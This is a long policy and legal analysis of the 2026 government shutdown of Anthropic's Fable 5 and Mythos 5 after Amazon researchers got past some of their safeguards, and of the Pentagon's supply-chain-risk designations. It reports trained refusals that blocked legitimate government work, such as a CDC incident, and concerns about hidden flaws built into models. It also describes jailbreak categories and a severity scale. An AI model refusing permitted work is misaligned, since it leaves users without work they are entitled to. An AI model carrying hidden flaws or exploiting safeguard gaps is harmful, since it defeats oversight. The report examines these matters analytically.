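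Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so some people in the government already wanted access restricted when Amazon's warning arrived.

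Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. While testing Fable 5, its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

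Accounts of June 12 differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. An official said the administration had already spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The 90-minute deadline in the Anthropic source's account applied to the phone demand, but some later summaries attach it to the written order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately.

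In that letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back that evening after realising that the order effectively meant a complete shutdown, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, Commerce wrote a rule about foreigners in order to withdraw the models from Americans as well.

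### How export controls reached American users

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS, the department's export control bureau, applies the law through detailed regulations, usually by publishing a list of controlled items that companies can check to see whether they need a licence. BIS can act much more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, with no public consultation first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

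The order also covered deemed exports. A deemed export occurs when a foreign person receives controlled technology inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. A French engineer working in the United States on a temporary visa would count as a foreign person, but one with a green card would not.

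Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have needed to know the citizenship or immigration status of every user in the United States, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

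Early reports disagreed about which legal power Commerce had used, because the letter was still secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed to the power to stop exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction, which Commerce has often used for is-informed letters about chips. That was a reasonable guess, but the letter shows it was wrong. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in it:

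- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert as saying that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before. Lutnick did not explain in the letter how a foreign intelligence service would get or use the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Such use would help justify the order, but Semafor could not establish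 what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former AI and crypto czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, the export controls were a reluctant last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

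Officials had good reason to take any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards seriously. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had also spent two months telling the government that this capability was too dangerous for general release.

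Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not exposed this capability. The company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

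Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A user who gets past a classifier may therefore have reached only the requests in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes beyond it and unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within the margin. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully jailbreak-proof, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

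Anthropic and US officials were largely arguing about different risks. Anthropic assessed what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model, while officials worried about what someone might obtain from it with a better method. The evidence favours Anthropic's assessment of what the researchers obtained.

Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, but Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and should never have triggered an export control. Moussouris also knows export controls. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate international controls on hacking software. The security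 specialists who signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, initially more than 80 of them, had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how serious this jailbreak was.

Moussouris also said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did produce a fix, a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so she was at least partly right that a fix would make the model less useful.

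The fix also bears on the claim that Amodei refused to act. Anthropic trained the classifier in roughly the two weeks after the order and could hardly have done so in 90 minutes, so the June 12 demand was in practice a demand to withdraw the models. The fairest criticism of Anthropic is that it could still have paused Fable 5 for a few days while both sides checked the report. Amodei instead argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow.

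CAISI's view of the safeguards is known only second-hand. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's changes insufficient and that this led to further fixes. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be very strong in general and still let one technique through. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that even very strong safeguards would fail.

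The amount of testing behind the order is also disputed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. However, Transformer had reported that CAISI's work apparently had little effect on the decision. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, so the government had about a day to assess Amazon's finding, unless it already knew about it. It may have known, since one source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

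### Is using a model remotely an export?

The most serious legal objection is that Anthropic did not export anything when a foreigner used Fable 5. The user typed a request and received an answer, but the model's weights stayed on the servers, so the user benefited from the technology without possessing it.

For years, BIS had treated similar services as outside its rules. Companies relied on three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House probably would not have needed the bill if BIS already had that power, though courts don't always give much weight to a bill that has not become law.

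Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases a further argument on the rule that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Commerce could reply that people can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay points out that the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct their source code.

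Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but blocking every answer to every foreigner, including essay help, is much harder to justify unless Commerce can show that Anthropic's filters don't work. Lutnick also restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help develop.

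Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's position was. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote before the letter was public. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* called the government's case persuasive, on the grounds that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, Commerce should stop the deemed exports first and settle the technical dispute later. That reasoning is sensible if using the model is a deemed export, but it does not address the objection that ordinary use isn't one. Commerce could probably have controlled the weights, but its ban on ordinary use probably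 went further than the law allows.

Both grounds in the letter have weaknesses. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered the whole world, including close allies. Commerce could answer that a Russian intelligence service would hide its location and identity when signing up. Even so, Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

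In a letter, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the same section of the act as the emerging-technology power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't require one, unlike ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. This does not clearly answer the members' question, which was about what Commerce must do before it identifies an emerging technology.

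Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

### One company and no published standard

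The four House members also asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other models against that standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The answers were not in any published rule.

An anonymous official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This gives a reason for treating Anthropic differently, since its model was the most capable. But developers need to know how the government measures that level, and they can't learn this from the official's remark. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

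Some people suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this easier to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security.

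Officials' handling of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests they were worried about more than one company. But they only asked OpenAI to limit its release, while they gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to the request, which may explain the difference. This evidence does not prove retaliation, but Commerce cannot easily rule it out without a published standard.

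### The order and the licensing disclaimer

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. If it had, Commerce would have been defying the president, but the US official who spoke to Axios said Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction.

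But the disclaimer covers only the voluntary testing framework and leaves agencies' other powers intact. Commerce relied on the 2018 act, so the export order did not legally contradict the executive order.

The cutoff fits badly with the voluntary framework. Developers had heard that they could release models without the government's permission, and then the government cut off access to one. At the House hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignore the order's process, and that companies now know this, S&P Global reported. A developer that stays out of the voluntary framework therefore has to expect that BIS may use export controls against it.

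That threat will probably lead developers to give agencies their models earlier, but it may also make them more guarded about bad news. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon's researchers did what outside testers should do, and their finding led to the shutdown of a partner's product within days, so the next company to find such a flaw may be more careful about whom it tells.

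Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but that this order did not follow such a process.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, became one of its main negotiators and could go through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. ONCD, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House science office joined the technical talks.

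On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the block. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so employers did not have to sort staff by nationality. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5.

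Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for the other Glasswing partners.

The withdrawal was conditional. Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had undertaken to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce may impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", and the first of these conditions is broad enough to cover almost anything. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

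Anthropic set out its own, more detailed version in four commitments:

- **Early access:** government partners will receive models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Information about safeguards:** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June 2 order created.
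- **Joint research:** the company will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard:** it will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

Much of this builds on testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Given how the dispute began, the promise to report significant jailbreaks matters most, because officials would hear of the next one from Anthropic as well as from its investors. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and that is what it and the government had disagreed about.

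### A scale for jailbreaks

To narrow that disagreement, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposed scale is broadly similar to the system security teams use to score software flaws, and it has four criteria. The last column of the table gives a rough, unofficial estimate of how Amazon's finding would score on each, based on Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's account.

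| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, since it gave access to a limited kind of work |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone can turn it into an attack with little skill or effort | Probably low, since the researchers needed several manual steps |
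| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Uncertain; the report was private, but the requests were ordinary |

Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers were already using against power grids or banks. It also planned a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

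With such a scale, officials on June 12 could have asked for a score and argued about a particular criterion. They might still have ordered the shutdown, because a low score for one jailbreak is weak evidence that nobody will soon find a worse one. Anthropic's outline doesn't specify who would settle a disagreement over a score, and several of the companies drafting the scale make models it would cover.

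## Can a developer set limits on military use?

A developer can refuse to sell the US military a model without usage limits, and the military can refuse to buy a model that has them. The harder legal question is whether the government may also label that developer a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic that label in March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department's export order. It issued two designations, each under a different procurement statute. By the end of September, one court had struck down the first and another had upheld the second.

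### The contract and the two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

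Anthropic could not technically enforce these two limits or see what the military asked Claude to do, so it relied on the contract alone. The department had accepted the terms without complaint. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

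Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. Giving the first reason was close to an ordinary briefing, since a developer was telling officials what its model could not safely do.

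Hegseth's answer was mostly about authority. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. His point was serious, because elected leaders answer for military decisions and a software supplier doesn't. But the department could have kept its authority by choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

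Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

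Anthropic received the formal paperwork afterwards, on March 4, in two letters that each designated it a supply-chain risk under a different statute, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The department's technology chief soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court media reports that identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

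Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception to a limit. A military would understandably dislike that arrangement. Still, on March 4, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

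### Why there were two lawsuits

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently and require suppliers to sue in different courts. Anthropic therefore had to file two lawsuits, both on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on attacks through the Pentagon's technology suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
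| What the department must do | Consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress | Consider less intrusive measures, and give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which may come later in an urgent case |
| What it bars | Supplying technology for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | Supplying information technology to the department more generally, including technology embedded in other products |
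| Whom it reaches | The supplier, and contractors that would build its products into those systems | The supplier, and contractors that would use its products in covered work for the department |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Government lawyers accepted in the San Francisco case that the section 3252 designation did not prohibit a defence contractor from using Claude under an ordinary commercial licence to write software for a weapons system. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, warns that an aggressive reading of section 4713 might prohibit this. The firm says contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must look for a designated supplier's products, report any within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with them within ten. However, Wiley noted in April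 that the government had not issued a formal exclusion order against Anthropic under the 2018 act.

Anna Hickey of the legal publication Lawfare explains that a supplier has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's San Francisco suit challenged the section 3252 designation as well as Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which were not part of the designation.

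### The San Francisco case

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court for Northern California, temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban. The order and the ban went far beyond military systems. In her opinion, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she pointed out that a company using Claude to run a customer service chatbot could not have worked as a defence contractor.

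Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. The next day the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, restored Anthropic's products to its systems. Both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

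Lin issued her final ruling in the case on August 27, again in Anthropic's favour on nearly every claim. Much of the ruling depended on how Claude works. Michael had feared that Anthropic would interfere with the model during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the department's systems. To alter Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using.

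The government then cited a different risk, that Anthropic might build hidden flaws into a future model. Nobody can inspect any developer's large models fully enough to rule this out, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining basis for distinguishing Anthropic was its claim that it could not trust the company.

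Distrust of a supplier is not enough to invoke Section 3252. Lin reasoned in March that Congress wrote it to stop adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and that an American supplier did not become an adversary by publicly criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. In August she held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition. The Pentagon had also admitted procedural errors, and its records did not show what less intrusive measures it had considered.

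Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim must show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin found that motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

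Government lawyers replied that they would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked with the same two limits for two years. The lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. By that reasoning, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

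She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Doing so might have cleared up the mistake about remote access. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, criticised the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but a weaker reason to make a museum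 agency or a contractor's customer service department do the same.

### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On April 8 three D.C. Circuit judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described it as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company and were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

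Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May 19 hearing. Lin later treated this opacity as a reason to doubt the designation, because all the competing models shared it.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas that Rao joined. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as finding no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

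Katsas also responded to the point about remote access. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department can't use old versions forever, so the company's choices will eventually reach military systems. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted Claude had refused tasks that government users wanted done. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

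There is only weak evidence that the military version of Claude would stop working in a battle. The government's lawyers in San Francisco repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident does show that trained refusals can get in the way of legitimate government work.

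The majority thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It excused the lack of advance notice because the department had sent its supporting materials on March 19 and Anthropic had been able to respond. On June 3 Hegseth refused to change his decision, so the majority thought earlier notice would not have helped. On speech, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation.

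Henderson, dissenting, read the word "manipulate" together with the verbs around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In that context, she thought, it means intentional and deceptive subversion, which does not describe a supplier that openly states its limits and enforces them honestly. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

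Her warning matters to other developers too, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, those refusals could count as manipulating a product to deny its function. The department would still have to find that the risk justified exclusion, but the majority gave it broad discretion to do so. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and said it adds to contractors' uncertainty.

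Henderson's interpretation of the statute seems better. Congress put "manipulate" at the end of a list of hostile acts, and a published contract term doesn't fit well in that list. But the majority also has a reasonable textual argument. Congress wrote "adversary" in section 3252 but "any person" in this statute eight years later, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further.

### How far the rulings conflict

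The difference in wording explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that section's definition is narrower. The newer law could therefore cover an honest supplier that the older one would not.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts reviewed decisions Hegseth made on the same day, largely for reasons in the same memo. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to the refusal of a contract term. The timing fits either explanation because Amodei refused the term in his public statement.

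Lin has the stronger case on the wider measures, because a dispute over a military contract can't explain a ban on Claude at civilian agencies or an order to contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. On why the department itself stopped using Claude, the D.C. Circuit is more persuasive, since a customer that can't get the terms it wants has an ordinary reason to leave. But a customer can leave without calling the supplier a national security threat, and Michael's memo relied heavily on Anthropic's statements to the press.

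On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

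For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 act. Lin's ruling blocks the president's ban at other agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with contractors. Neither court questioned the government's right to decline a product, but the judges disagreed about when it may exclude a supplier as a security risk.

The courts did not decide whether the government may forbid a model. Anthropic could sell Claude to the public throughout the dispute, and the designations gave the Pentagon no say over when the company released its next model. But Anthropic told Lin that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the measures, and it estimated that the measures, if left fully in place, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company facing losses on that scale may give in to a demand that the government has no legal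 power to impose.

### Mythos Preview during the dispute

While the Pentagon was defending its designations, other parts of the government were seeking or using Mythos Preview. Amodei discussed possible collaboration on the model with senior White House officials on April 17. According to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, NASA had begun to deploy Mythos Preview weeks after cutting off at least some of Anthropic's services.

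Lin's March injunction had lifted the president's ban by then, so civilian agencies could use the model. The NSA's use is harder to explain because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the section 4713 designation was still in force.

Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because an agency might trust a model to look for flaws in software, where staff can check each result, and still not want it in a system that directs weapons. The government could have made this argument, but Lin wrote that it had offered no evidence to explain the contradiction.

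### What other developers agreed to

In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet on the agreements does not name the companies or mention any limits on use. Hegseth's January instruction suggests that the agreements allow "any lawful use", but a contract with that phrase can also include technical or procedural safeguards.

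OpenAI's earlier deal may have set limits on military use. OpenAI announced it hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but his complaint implies that the Pentagon had accepted at least some safeguards from another supplier. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could stop a use it objected to or had only described how its model would normally behave.

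Trump's June memorandum on defence and intelligence AI addresses Michael's original fear more directly. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. Agencies can write that condition into every supplier's contract, whatever the supplier has said in public. This condition would not settle the argument over trained refusals, because a developer chooses those before it delivers the model.

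## What other legal powers could stop a model in the United States?

Congress has never passed a law giving a federal agency general power to ban dangerous AI models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export controls. The government could also try other old powers over defence production, dealings with foreigners, consumer protection and computer crime. Private groups can ask a state court for an injunction.

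A government might want to halt a model's training, block its release in the United States, or recall it after the developer has published the weights. Several of the powers in this section could plausibly halt training or block a release, but most would either work slowly or rely on a legal theory that no court has accepted. None could recall published weights. A court can order the developer to take the files down, but by then many people may have copies, some of them abroad.

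### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president his broadest power over American industry. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, divides the Act's main power to compel companies into two parts. A priority order puts the government ahead of a company's other customers, so Anthropic might have to serve the Pentagon first. Agencies use such orders regularly, including for software. The president can also make a company accept new work, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has rarely used allocation since.

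A priority order can't directly stop a model, because it makes a company do something, but an allocation order might. Commerce's regulations allow directives that make a company stop or reduce production of an item, or stop using particular facilities. Computing power would be the best target. The president could divert a data centre from a commercial training run to defence work, possibly within days.

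Blocking a release would be harder. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might qualify, but a finished model probably wouldn't, because a developer can copy it almost for free. A scarcity finding is also about getting enough of something for defence, and here the government would want less of it. Government lawyers could argue that the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a strong hacking model threatens, but that wouldn't show that the model is scarce.

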